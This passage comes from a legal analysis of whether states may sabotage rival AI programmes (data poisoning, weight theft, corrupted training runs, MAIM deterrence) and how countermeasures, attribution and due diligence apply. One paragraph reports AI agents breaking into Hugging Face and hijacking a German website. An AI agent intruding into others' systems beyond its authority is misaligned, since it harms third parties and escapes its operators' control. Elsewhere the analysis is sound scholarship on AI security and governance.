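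But the server in Deeks's example belongs to the government responsible for the attack. F is a private company, and A's need for speed or secrecy does not explain why F should suffer for something B did.

If B has copied A's weights, the copy itself is a more obvious target. Lahmann describes a five-stage German plan for responding to cyberattacks. The fourth stage would let officials enter the attacking system and delete stolen data, and the fifth would let them physically destroy servers, for instance by using malware to disable the cooling. Deleting the weights from a computer belonging to B's intelligence service would be much more closely connected to the original wrong than anything A could do to an uninvolved F. But it might achieve little, because B can easily make more copies. If B has given F a copy, A has a better reason to enter F's computers, but only to remove A's weights, not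 to delete the models F trained itself.

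## The view that much cyber sabotage breaks no rule

Both readings assume that B broke the law when it attacked A's programme. On the third view, much cyber sabotage is hostile but breaches no duty one state owes another, so it needs no excuse.

### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging China's AI

Two American lawyers have applied this view to AI. Gary Corn teaches at American University in Washington, and Eric Jensen is the Tallinn Manual expert who described how its authors worked. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, asked whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by interfering with the data that Chinese systems learn from. One method is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips misleading examples into the training data so that the finished system gives skewed results.

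The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a chapter summary, points out that states have long sabotaged each other in peacetime. Germany blew up war supplies in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. In the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that, according to the summary, led to a major pipeline disaster. These episodes do not show that the law permits sabotage, and in 1939 an American-German claims commission held Germany responsible for the New York explosion.

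Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force. They say it could be a prohibited intervention, but only if the United States meant to dictate China's conduct or take away a choice that belongs to China. They would therefore judge each operation on its facts. They conclude that a carefully designed operation could slow Chinese AI without being a use of force or a prohibited intervention, and that international law would not otherwise forbid it. They say they are not recommending such an operation.

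They also find that China's own conduct could rarely justify sabotage. Developing AI is extremely unlikely to count as an armed attack or the imminent threat of one, so the United States could not plead self-defence. In most cases it is also not a prohibited intervention in American affairs, so there is no breach for countermeasures to answer. Their case for sabotage therefore doesn't depend on China having done anything wrong, and a Chinese lawyer could use the same argument to defend sabotage of American AI projects.

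The summary leaves out sovereignty, which the full chapter reviews. The omission matters because Corn and Jensen's conclusion holds only if respect for sovereignty is not a separate duty, or if the operation is too minor to breach it.

### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

A sovereign state has supreme authority within its own territory. Governments agree that the bans on force and intervention protect this authority, but they disagree about whether one state can violate another's sovereignty without using force or coercion.

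Britain says that sovereignty alone does not prohibit cyber activity. In a 2018 speech, reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)*, Jeremy Wright said he was not persuaded that the general principle of sovereignty bans any cyber activity beyond what the ban on intervention covers. Just Security read this as a rejection of the Tallinn Manual's view. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) explained that a prohibition must be clearly established in a treaty or in custom, and that sovereignty is too general a concept to supply one. In *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022), Suella Braverman, then attorney general, added that the law must leave room for the legitimate cyber activity that crosses borders millions of times a second.

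Britain has an interest in the answer because its National Cyber Force can conduct offensive operations, and fewer prohibitions leave it more room to do so. UK Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2026) records that a minister said in October 2026 that states have a right to develop such capabilities but must use them in line with international law. But the British position also prevents Britain from calling an intrusion into its own networks unlawful merely because the computers are on British soil.

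Few governments have followed it. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) covers 27 national positions and the joint position of the African Union's 55 members. Australia seemed to side with Britain, and Israel was not ready to accept a rule of territorial sovereignty in cyberspace. The United States said in 2020 that there did not appear to be a rule making every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace unlawful, which leaves open that some are unlawful.

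Most NATO members that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule that a state can breach, according to a study for the CCDCOE by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, described in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*. By early 2026, 27 of the 32 allies were on record, ten of them only through a joint European Union declaration. JURIST's *EU Council approves declaration on international law in cyberspace* (2024) reports that the declaration is meant to prohibit cyber activities that violate another state's sovereignty. States beyond the 37 with positions of their own have therefore also spoken, and The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, puts the total at more than 100.

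Court decisions also favour the majority. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the British Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping Albanian waters for mines without permission. Kułaga cites two later cases involving Nicaragua in which the Court again treated sovereignty as something a state can violate. Britain can answer that these cases concerned ships, aircraft or people physically entering another country, but it would be odd if the law barred a state from sending an engineer to do something and left it free to do the same thing remotely.

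The majority finds it harder to say how much interference violates sovereignty. As Tsvetelina van Benthem explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), the Tallinn Manual recognises two grounds for finding a violation: infringement of the state's territorial integrity, and interference with functions that only a government can perform, such as collecting taxes.

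Kasper and Veersalu found that most NATO allies would probably consider an operation a violation if it caused substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, on another state's territory. These allies would disregard negligible effects and judge everything in between case by case. The African Union, in its 2024 common position, rejects any minimum level of harm and treats any unauthorised access by one state to computers on another's territory as unlawful.

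### When interference becomes coercion

Britain and the majority both accept the ban on intervention. The International Court of Justice explained it in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. A prohibited intervention involves coercion over a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy.

A is entitled to decide whether to run an AI programme, but it is less clear that B coerced A. Chatham House (2019) defines coercion narrowly, as behaviour that deprives a state of its free will to compel an outcome or conduct on a matter reserved to that state. B would meet this test if it locked A's computers and refused to release them until A gave up military AI. It probably would not if it secretly corrupted the training run and hoped that A would blame a software bug, since A cannot give in to a demand it has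 never received. A could reply that a three-month delay is itself an outcome B imposed.

Braverman took a wider view, which Lawfare contrasted with the Court's focus on free choice. She argued that a state can coerce another by depriving it of control over something it is entitled to decide, even if nobody can identify a specific act the victim had to perform or abandon. On this reading A has a much better case, because it had decided to train a model and B took control of the result.

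But almost any successful sabotage deprives its victim of control over something. If that were enough, Britain would be close to accepting the sovereignty rule it rejects. Braverman avoided this by requiring governments to consider an operation's scale and effects, and by choosing serious examples, such as disabled hospital computers, a failed national energy supply chain, a disrupted tax system and an election that cannot take place. She did not mention AI research, although she said the list was not exhaustive.

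Corn and Jensen put more weight on what the attacker intends. Their approach makes the law hard to apply to covert operations, because A can measure its losses but may never see the order that explains why B caused them.

Corn and Jensen also think that who owns the data may affect whether an operation touches a matter reserved to the state, though it has little bearing on coercion. A's programme is a state project, whereas F makes its own commercial decisions, so on this point B's attack on A's programme is closer to a prohibited intervention than the same attack on F would be.

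### Espionage and the copying of weights

No general rule of international law forbids espionage as such. Governments spy on each other constantly and have shown little interest in regulating it. Negotiators in UN talks on cyberspace routinely leave espionage out because it is politically difficult, according to *UN Norms*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. Braverman described information-gathering as a routine and legitimate part of international relations and contrasted it with coercion.

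Corn and Jensen rely on a comparison with espionage to argue that no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself. They are right about that, but it doesn't prove much. International law has no rule against arson as such either, yet a state that sent agents to burn down another country's parliament would plainly break the law. Unlike sabotage, espionage also usually leaves the victim's property working, which may be one reason governments put up with it.

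The way a state spies can still be unlawful. If B's agents broke into A's embassy to copy files, they would breach the rules that protect diplomatic premises. If they entered A's data centre to copy the weights onto a hard drive, most governments that treat sovereignty as a rule would have good grounds to call it a violation. Copying the weights over the internet from an office in B is harder to classify, because B's agents never enter A and A's computers keep working.

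Some people think remote copying is unlawful too. The African Union's position would cover it, since under that position unauthorised access is unlawful even if it causes no further harm. A commentator in The National wrote that espionage and data theft are illegal and violate sovereignty, although they do not amount to force. States that look for harmful effects on A's territory would find it harder to agree, since A has lost only its lead over a rival.

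Model weights are also trade secrets. G20 leaders agreed in 2015 that no country should conduct or support the theft of intellectual property by cyber means to give its companies a commercial advantage. That agreement would cover B if it copied the weights to help F compete, but it was a political commitment, so breaking it does not by itself entitle A to take countermeasures. A can still prosecute B's spies under its own criminal law if it catches them.

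### How the three attacks come out

| B's attack | If sovereignty is a rule | If only force and coercive intervention count |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A's weights remotely | Disputed; lawful for states that require harmful effects, unlawful for those that object to any intrusion | Almost certainly lawful |
| Corrupts a training run | Probably unlawful, but a state that insists on physical damage could disagree | Lawful on a narrow reading of coercion, arguable on a wider one |
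| Physically wrecks servers | Unlawful | Unlawful if it counts as force or as coercion |

The disagreement makes the most practical difference for the corrupted training run, which falls in the middle range that most NATO allies would judge case by case. The damage was expensive and B caused it on purpose, which favours A. B would stress that the computers were unharmed and that A could run the training again. Neither state could be sure of winning in court.

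A could strengthen its case by showing what the programme was for. If A was building a system to run air defences, B interfered with something that only governments do. If A was building a general research model, that argument is weaker, because companies build those too. Van Benthem suggests that the status a state gives to AI at home may also matter. Britain, for example, designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Such a designation cannot by itself make B's act unlawful, because a state cannot impose duties on other states through its own legislation, but it is evidence that an attack would have serious effects.

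The wrecked servers are easier to classify as a breach. If sovereignty is a rule, physical damage on A's territory is the clearest example of breaking it. On the British view, A would have to show force or coercion, which would be easier the more B had destroyed.

### The same freedom for both states

If B broke no rule when it corrupted the training run, B owes A no compensation and A has no right to take countermeasures. But A may then do the same to B's AI programme, and perhaps to F, as retorsion, without making a demand, giving notice or choosing a reversible method.

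But A has to be careful about its purpose. If it interrupts F's computing simply to slow a competitor, it is doing what B did. If it does so to make B pay for the ruined training run, it is demanding money that, on this view, B does not owe. If coercion is judged by intent, that demand makes A's reply more coercive than the attack that provoked it. A countermeasure has to put pressure on the other government, but without an earlier breach by that government, the same pressure can turn an otherwise lawful act into a prohibited intervention.

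A therefore cannot safely argue that its reply is lawful whether or not corrupting a training run is. If such sabotage is unlawful, the reply must be a valid countermeasure, so A must demand that B make good the injury and act in order to bring that about. If A relies instead on such sabotage being lawful, it is safer to demand nothing. But if A makes no demand and a court later decides that sovereignty is a rule, A has committed a breach and has no excuse for it.

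The effects must also be similar. A short interruption of F's computing may do less harm than B did, but deleting F's only copy of a model that took a year to train would do more. If hospitals or banks in B depend on F's systems, the interruption comes closer to Braverman's examples. Destroying F's data centre is a different kind of act, and the corrupted training run would not make it lawful.

If both governments accept the third view, their sabotage is lawful and the rule that countermeasures end with reparation no longer limits it. Either state could carry on for as long as it thought the competition worth winning. This is the sort of escalation that supporters of the strict reading fear.

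### Threatened sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. They are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might endanger them all. The three expect rivals to disable any project that seems to be heading towards superintelligence, and knowing this should deter every government from trying to build it.

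They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their example of an escalation ladder begins with spying on AI developers. It then moves to stealing model weights and covertly degrading training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and then to physical strikes. B's three attacks on A would all fit on this ladder.

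Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states prepare better cyberattacks so that they need not resort to physical ones, and that they try to spare data centres that only run services for consumers. They also point out that training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, which gives a saboteur cover. In their chapter on deterrence, they do not discuss whether any of these attacks would be lawful.

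Countermeasures and MAIM both use harmful acts to change what another government does. But a countermeasure responds to a breach that has already happened, while MAIM is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, not in response to an attack, and that the threat of disruption could deter even if nobody could trace the sabotage.

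Corn and Jensen's argument doesn't support MAIM much either. It is strongest for an operation that slows a rival without trying to dictate its choices. Under MAIM, one state threatens to sabotage another's project unless that state abandons the project or opens it to inspection. This threat is coercive even under the narrow definition, and it concerns a matter that the target is entitled to decide for itself. A threat of physical strikes would also conflict with the UN Charter's ban on threatening force.

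The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that it "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage can be a proportionate response.

They have a serious point about the danger, but self-defence in international law requires an armed attack that is under way or imminent. Corn and Jensen thought that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to qualify. A government might have a better case against a rival that was about to finish a superintelligent system and had announced that it would use the system to disarm everyone else, but few projects will be so clear in their progress and purpose.

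Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to adapt as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, though they concede that building it is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that people currently see training an AI as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. They were asking whether MAIM would work, not whether it would be lawful, but the attitudes they describe also matter for customary law. The law could change if most governments came to treat an attempt to build superintelligence as an attack, but so far that shift is only a prediction.

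### Why building a powerful AI is not a breach

A may take countermeasures only if B has broken a duty it owes to A. Fear of what B or F is building is not enough, even if A has good reason for it. No general rule forbids a state to train a powerful AI model or to let a company do so. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits the level of a state's armaments unless the state has accepted that limit. It would be strange if the law were stricter about a computer program that might one day have military uses than about weapons themselves.

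B could still break the law in how it handles AI. Most NATO allies believe that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber acts, although Britain and the United States deny that this duty binds states in cyberspace yet.

The problem has already arisen. Van Benthem recounts that AI agents belonging to OpenAI compromised the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that a group of them had hijacked a German website that spring. If F's agents kept breaking into computers in A, and B knew and did nothing, A could complain about B's failure to stop the break-ins, but not about F building the agents.

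A could stretch this argument to cover a project that seems likely to escape human control and cause harm abroad. A would have to show that the harm was foreseeable and that B had failed to take reasonable care, which would be hard because experts disagree so much about the risk. A would also be asking for permission to act before any harm had occurred.

A treaty would give A a much firmer basis. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask whether states should write the red lines of a sabotage regime into international agreements. They also leave open which responses would be permissible and whether states have sabotaged private companies before.

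If A and B had agreed not to let AI systems design their successors without human supervision, and B broke that agreement, A would be an injured state. It could take countermeasures after following any dispute procedure in the treaty. It might justify temporarily interrupting the forbidden project, but not destroying the building that housed it.

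## Proving which state is responsible for the attack

A may respond only if it can connect the breach to B, even where B has plainly broken the law. In the invented case, B's intelligence service carried out the attack, but A does not know that at first. A's engineers may find only corrupted training data, an unfamiliar program and a trail of rented computers in four countries.

### From a computer to a government

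A 2026 Chatham House study of the hackers Russia uses as proxies distinguishes between technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution traces an operation to its source by examining the malicious software, the network it passed through and the attackers' habits. Political attribution is a government's public accusation against another state. Legal attribution is the conclusion that the conduct counts as a state's own under the rules of state responsibility. The study finds that governments rarely mention international law when they make public accusations. They may lack evidence, fear retaliation or prefer vague rules that leave them free to run their own operations. A government that publicly accuses another state has therefore not necessarily established the legal attribution that a countermeasure requires.

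Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, recounts how long it took to attribute the hack of the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. A security firm told the committee within a day that the intrusion came from Russia. WikiLeaks published the stolen emails in July 2016, and the US government publicly blamed the Russian government in October. The intelligence agencies did not agree until December that Russian military intelligence officials had directed the delivery of the emails to WikiLeaks. A private firm can often show that Russians were responsible for an intrusion, but showing that the Russian state was responsible is much harder. The United States responded with sanctions and expulsions, which Banks classes as retorsion, so a mistake about the culprit would not in itself have made them unlawful.

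### Whose conduct counts as the state's own

B is responsible for its intelligence service's actions under Article 4, so the difficulty is linking the attack to the service. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 05*, an invented case in the Cyber Law Toolkit, investigators trace part of an attack to another government's computers. This suggests that the government may have been involved but does not prove it, since outsiders can break into government computers too. The investigators then identify two of that state's officers. CCDCOE now treats the state as responsible, even if the officers exceeded their orders, and does not require proof of who gave those orders. A would similarly need to identify the unit or officers who corrupted its training run, but not the minister who approved the operation.

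Article 5 covers bodies outside the government when they exercise governmental authority that national law has given them. A private railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards make an arrest, but not when it sells tickets. Few hackers would qualify, because governments seldom pass laws authorising hackers to attack other countries.

Under Article 8, the conduct of private people and companies counts as a state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák, an international lawyer, argues that these are three separate standards, so meeting one is enough. Instructions are the simplest. If B pays a security company to plant malware in A's data centre, the company's act counts as B's.

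Control is harder to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed and supported the contras, rebels who depended on it heavily. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but not for everything the contras did, as the International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary on Article 8. To attribute the contras' abuses to the United States, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place.

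In the 1999 Tadić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test than the International Court's: whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group. A state had such control if it helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as funding and equipping it. But the tribunal was deciding whether a conflict was international so that it could try an individual, and the International Court has kept its own test for state responsibility.

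Hackers often fall outside Article 8 even when a government benefits from their work. According to Chatham House, a state is not responsible for hackers' actions merely because it funds them, suggests targets or tolerates what they do. Article 8 covers hired hackers when the state orders the particular operation, but a government may pay a group regularly and let it choose its own victims. If a state hires a group to plant malware in one country's networks and the group uses it against another country instead, the Tallinn Manual's experts would not attribute that attack to the state. The state could still be responsible if it had effective control of the group's operation, even though the group ignored a particular order.

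Some lawyers want a lower threshold for attributing cyber operations to states. The existing tests date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which mostly came from states. Hackers can buy their tools cheaply and need little help, so a government can prompt an attack with just a hint. But a lower threshold would expose more states to countermeasures for attacks they did not order. Chatham House expects that any change would take years, since some states benefit from the present rules.

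Finally, under Article 11 a state becomes responsible for private conduct if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it to put pressure on the United States. The International Court held that the continuing occupation had become an act of the Iranian state. Praise alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that "patriotic hackers" might have interfered in American elections, but Chatham House thinks such remarks would probably not meet the test by themselves. If hackers locked A's computers and B's government announced that they would stay locked until A gave up its programme, A would have a much better case for holding B responsible.

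### How much evidence A needs

No general rule fixes the amount of evidence a state must have before it responds. The Tallinn Manual's experts thought a state must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances, taking account of how reliable, direct and specific its information is. A well-placed human source may make up for weak technical evidence.

The experts thought that a graver breach generally calls for more confidence about who was responsible, because it allows a stronger response. But a state under a devastating attack may have to act on less evidence than one that faces a minor disruption and has time to investigate. A could reasonably act sooner if B's agents were still destroying its systems than if an attack on a training run had already ended. Urgency would not excuse A for rushing to delete F's models months later.

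Banks concludes that international law sets a very low bar for attribution. That is fair when A is deciding whether to act, because no outside body checks its evidence, but it would be misleading if the dispute later reached a court. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 06*, the state that took a countermeasure bears the burden of proving it was justified. The standard of proof is unsettled, but international courts have tended to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", which in practice means showing that the claim is substantially more likely than not to be true.

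A does not have to publish its evidence. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state judges the facts for itself and need not reveal its evidence before acting. CCDCOE records that Britain's Jeremy Wright also denied any legal duty to disclose it, and that Australia claims "sole discretion" over its attributions. In 2015 the UN's governmental experts agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but did not say how much evidence that takes or who should see it.

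The Tallinn experts saw some value in requiring states to publish their evidence, but found too little state practice to call this a legal duty. Governments often rely on classified sources, and publishing the evidence could show the attacker how they obtained it. But secrecy can harm innocent states that are wrongly accused, because they cannot rebut evidence they have not seen.

Private firms can supply some of the evidence. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published detailed evidence that a particular unit of the Chinese army was spying on American industry, and in May 2014 US prosecutors charged five members of the army. But such firms have services to sell, and they generally lack the human sources needed to link hackers to a government. A could ask several firms to examine the corrupted run and publish their findings, while keeping its own intelligence for private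 talks with B.

### What follows if A is wrong

On the strict view, a state that takes countermeasures bears the whole risk of a mistake, even one made in good faith. The International Law Commission writes in its commentary on Article 49 that such a state "acts at its peril", and CCDCOE applies this even to a state that met the Tallinn Manual's standard of reasonableness when it decided who had attacked it.

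Governments have sometimes looked to the Air Services award for more latitude, because the tribunal said that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others. The Commission warns against reading this as permission to act on a mere belief. It argues that France had in fact breached the agreement, and that the tribunal never decided that an "unjustified belief" in a breach would have been enough. The Commission's main text also makes the state bear the risk of any "incorrect assessment", which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a careful government's mistaken belief may still be justified.

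The case for leniency is strongest when a third state has deliberately framed B. CCDCOE's *Scenario 21* uses such a deception to examine whether a mistake of fact can reduce the deceived state's responsibility. A state may investigate properly and still blame the state that was framed. If this mistake always leads to liability, cautious governments may never respond to attacks, which will benefit skilled deceivers most.

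A full excuse would let A deny having breached any duty, even though it had attacked one of B's companies and B had also done nothing wrong. It is fairer to hold A responsible and take its care into account later, for example when the two governments settle what acknowledgement or apology A owes. A should still pay for the damage, because it chose to act on uncertain evidence. It could then try to recover its losses from the state that deceived it.

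A would owe compensation if it wrongly blamed B, which is another reason for A to prefer a reversible reply. It would owe F a day's lost business for a one-day interruption, but if it deleted the only copy of a model, it might owe more than it lost in the original attack.

A state that responds early may hit the wrong target, as Banks warns. If the state investigates for longer, it loses speed and perhaps surprise, but not necessarily its right to respond, because an injured state may also take countermeasures to obtain reparation for a breach that is over. Banks therefore overstates the danger of waiting for solid evidence in warning that the state may then seem to be punishing a finished breach.

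### When B failed to stop someone else

Suppose A traces the attack to servers in B but cannot link it to B's government. A may still have a claim, based on the duty not to let others knowingly use one's territory against the rights of other states. Lawyers call the care this requires due diligence. In CCDCOE's account of the duty in cyberspace, the victim state has to show all of the following:

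1. The operation infringed its rights.
2. The operation came from, or passed through, the host state's territory.
3. It would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out.
4. It had serious adverse consequences.
5. The host state knew about it or should have known.
6. The host state did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

In the scenario that accompanies this list, a cyber operation disables an airport's air traffic control and causes a fatal crash. The host state ignores the victim's request for help and says its laws bar it from interfering with privately owned computers. CCDCOE rejects this excuse because a state cannot use its own legislation to avoid an international duty. B could not refuse to act merely because the attackers' servers belonged to a company.

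The third condition raises the dispute over copying again. If B could lawfully have copied A's weights remotely, it breaches no duty by letting private hackers do the same.

Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Most states that have published positions say it does, according to Chatham House, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law, though Canada has said it is still studying the question and New Zealand has called it unsettled. Britain argues that states' description of the duty as a non-binding norm in UN talks suggests they had not yet accepted it as law. Supporters trace the duty to the International Court of Justice's Corfu Channel judgment, which long predates those talks.

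Even supporters of due diligence disagree about whether a state must actually know of the attack, and whether it must take precautions before one occurs. Okwori (2026) argues in *The Obligation Within the Obligation* that due diligence should include a duty to monitor networks. This would make it harder for a government to claim ignorance, but Okwori acknowledges that it raises questions about privacy and about what poorer states can afford.

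If the duty binds B, the breach that A answers is B's failure to act, not the attack itself. France and Switzerland have said explicitly that a state may take countermeasures in response to such a failure. A would then demand that B investigate and shut down the servers. Once B had done everything feasible, A would have to end its countermeasures even if the hackers escaped, because due diligence does not require B to succeed.

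A would also find it harder to recover its $400 million, because it would have to show that B's inaction caused the loss. B's inaction probably did not cause it if B learned of the attack only after the training run was ruined. The duty is more useful against an ongoing attack, because A could send B the addresses of the servers and ask for help, and B could then hardly claim not to know about them. CCDCOE also mentions a proposal, which is not the current rule, to attribute the attack itself to the host state if it failed to exercise due diligence. B would then be answerable for the whole loss.

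### Testing the rules on the 2026 distillation accusation

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The companies could get these outputs by putting huge numbers of questions to an American model, without needing its weights. The agencies recognise distillation as a legitimate research technique but call these campaigns malicious.

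In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They allegedly violated the American companies' terms of use by using resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions and hide who was asking. The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this.

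The allegations, even if all true, do not yet describe a breach by China. The accused are companies, and companies do not become state organs just because their government supports or even owns them. Building commercial models is not an exercise of governmental authority either. Under Article 8, the United States would need evidence that Chinese officials instructed the companies to distil American models, or directed or controlled the campaigns. An order naming the models to copy would be enough, and proof that officials supplied the accounts and supervised the extraction might be. Subsidies and a national plan to catch up with American AI would not be enough, nor would knowing about the campaigns. Under Article 11, China would have to adopt the campaigns as its own, and defending distillation as a normal technique would not meet that test.

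The evidence would also have to withstand scrutiny. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. This error does not disprove the campaign, but China would raise it if the United States relied on the agencies' document to justify a countermeasure.

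Even after attributing the attack to China, the United States would still have to identify a duty that China owed it. Terms of use are contracts with private companies, and breaking them does not by itself breach a duty between states. Most governments would struggle to find a violation of sovereignty because the American models kept working. The African Union's stricter position might help if buying access through disguised resellers counts as unauthorised access to a computer. A trade treaty that protects trade secrets could supply a clearer duty if a model's answers qualify as secrets. But members of the World Trade Organization need its authorisation before they retaliate for a breach of its agreements.

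China's alleged awareness matters most for a due diligence claim, because a state breaches that duty only if it knew of the conduct. The United States would still have to show that distillation would have been unlawful if China had done it directly. It would also be accusing China of breaching a duty that the United States itself does not accept as customary law.

The agencies recommend that American companies look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The companies can do all of that on their own systems, without anyone having to show that China broke the law.

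## Seeking cessation and reparation, not punishment

Suppose A can prove that B's intelligence service was behind the attack. Before it interferes with Firm F's computers, A has to decide what it wants B to do. Under Article 49, A may seek only cessation and reparation. It may not act to punish B or to slow F down.

Dias finds general agreement today that countermeasures are not meant to punish, though some lawyers once thought they were, as reprisals had been. Costa Rica repeated the point in its position on cyber operations. But Dias concedes that it may be hard in practice to tell retaliation from an attempt to restore legality. Governments can have mixed motives, and A's leaders may well be angry.

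One way to check A's purpose is to ask whether B could end the measure by doing what the law requires of it. A's reply looks like punishment if A would not restore F's computing even after B paid for the ruined training run, or if A has left nothing to restore. The same check rules out demands that go beyond B's duties, so A may insist that B pay for the damage but not that B give up its own AI programme.

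On Dias's account, the purpose test also makes a countermeasure unlawful if it can neither stop the breach nor induce the responsible state to repair it. State A therefore needs some reason to think that B's government cares what happens to F. If B's leaders regard F as a nuisance, a day without computing will hurt F but won't induce B to stop the breach or repair it.

### Before, during and after the breach

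A cannot take countermeasures against a breach that B has not yet committed. According to the International Law Commission, every government that addressed the point at a 1930 conference in The Hague said that a reprisal required an earlier wrongful act. The International Court of Justice said the same of countermeasures in 1997.

Some commentators want an exception that would allow anticipatory countermeasures in cyberspace. Deeks compares their argument to the one for anticipatory self-defence, which most states accept when an armed attack is imminent. The comparison is weak because a state that waits for an armed attack may lose lives or the ability to defend itself, whereas A can usually claim compensation for a corrupted training run. Deeks warns that, without clear messaging, the target of an anticipatory countermeasure may see it as an unprovoked violation.

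Preparing a countermeasure raises a similar problem. In a 2024 statement reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Countermeasures*, Austria says that, before a wrongful act has occurred, the law of state responsibility cannot justify breaking into another state's networks to plant "logic bombs", hidden code that does damage when triggered. Germany accepts that a state may scout a network to explore its options, but only if the scouting itself meets the conditions for countermeasures. A may need months to find a way into F's systems. Meanwhile, it can study F's software on its own machines, but if breaking into F's network would violate B's sovereignty, A cannot excuse the break-in by pointing to something B might do later.

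A may not have to wait for damage before taking countermeasures. Denmark holds that a state need not have suffered actual harm, even if its own defences stopped the operation. How early A may act also depends on how the disagreement about sovereignty is resolved. Suppose A's engineers find B's code in their training system before it has altered any data. If planting the code already violated A's sovereignty, the breach has happened and A's response is not anticipatory. If only harmful effects violate sovereignty, A can remove the code but has no right to take countermeasures.

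A can demand that B stop its operation while it continues, and can still seek reparation once it has ended, but some governments' descriptions of the law seem to leave out reparation after the operation ends. Denmark says that countermeasures may last only while the other state continues its illegal acts, although it also names reparation as one of their aims. The United States said in 2021 that a state must suspend countermeasures once the wrongful act has ceased, without mentioning the Commission's second condition, that the dispute must also be before a court. It may have been summarising Article 52(3) too briefly.

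If we took these statements literally, A could do nothing about a training run that B had finished corrupting before anyone noticed. The Commission rejected that result because it would protect any state that had stopped its breach, even if the breach was serious and the state refused to repair the damage. This reasoning is convincing, especially for cyber operations that last only minutes. Australia, Japan, Switzerland and Costa Rica all say that countermeasures may seek reparation.

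B's obligations would depend on the attack. B could pay to replace the wrecked servers. It could pay the $400 million for the corrupted training run or provide the computing for a new one. It cannot give back the three months, so it would have to compensate A for any loss the delay caused.

It is harder to say what A could demand over the copied weights. A still has them, so there is nothing to return, and A could not verify a promise by B to delete its copies. To argue that B's breach continues for as long as B keeps the weights, A would need to identify a duty that forbids B to keep or use them, not only one that forbids B to take them. This is because Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility distinguishes a continuing breach from a completed breach whose effects last.

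Reparation can also include satisfaction, such as an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that a state could properly take countermeasures merely to obtain satisfaction from a state that had stopped its breach and offered compensation. If B pays for the training run but refuses to admit anything, A should probably not sabotage F.

### When several attacks count as one

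A state that suffers many short cyber operations might never be able to demand cessation before an operation ends. Britain noted in 2021 that cyber activities may start and stop almost instantly, and said that a wider pattern of them might constitute a wrongful act that justifies a response. Deeks, citing Schmitt, similarly writes that if an act is one of a series of similar acts by the same state, countermeasures may continue after that act ends, to make the state abandon the pattern.

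Dias suggests looking at whether the same state carried out the operations, how close together they were and whether one led to another. Suppose B's service copied A's weights in January, corrupted the training run in March and was trying to enter A's data centre again in April. If the service used passwords stolen in January for both the March attack and the April attempt, A has a good argument that this is one campaign. If separate teams found separate ways in and had different aims, A may have only two finished breaches and a reason to expect a third.

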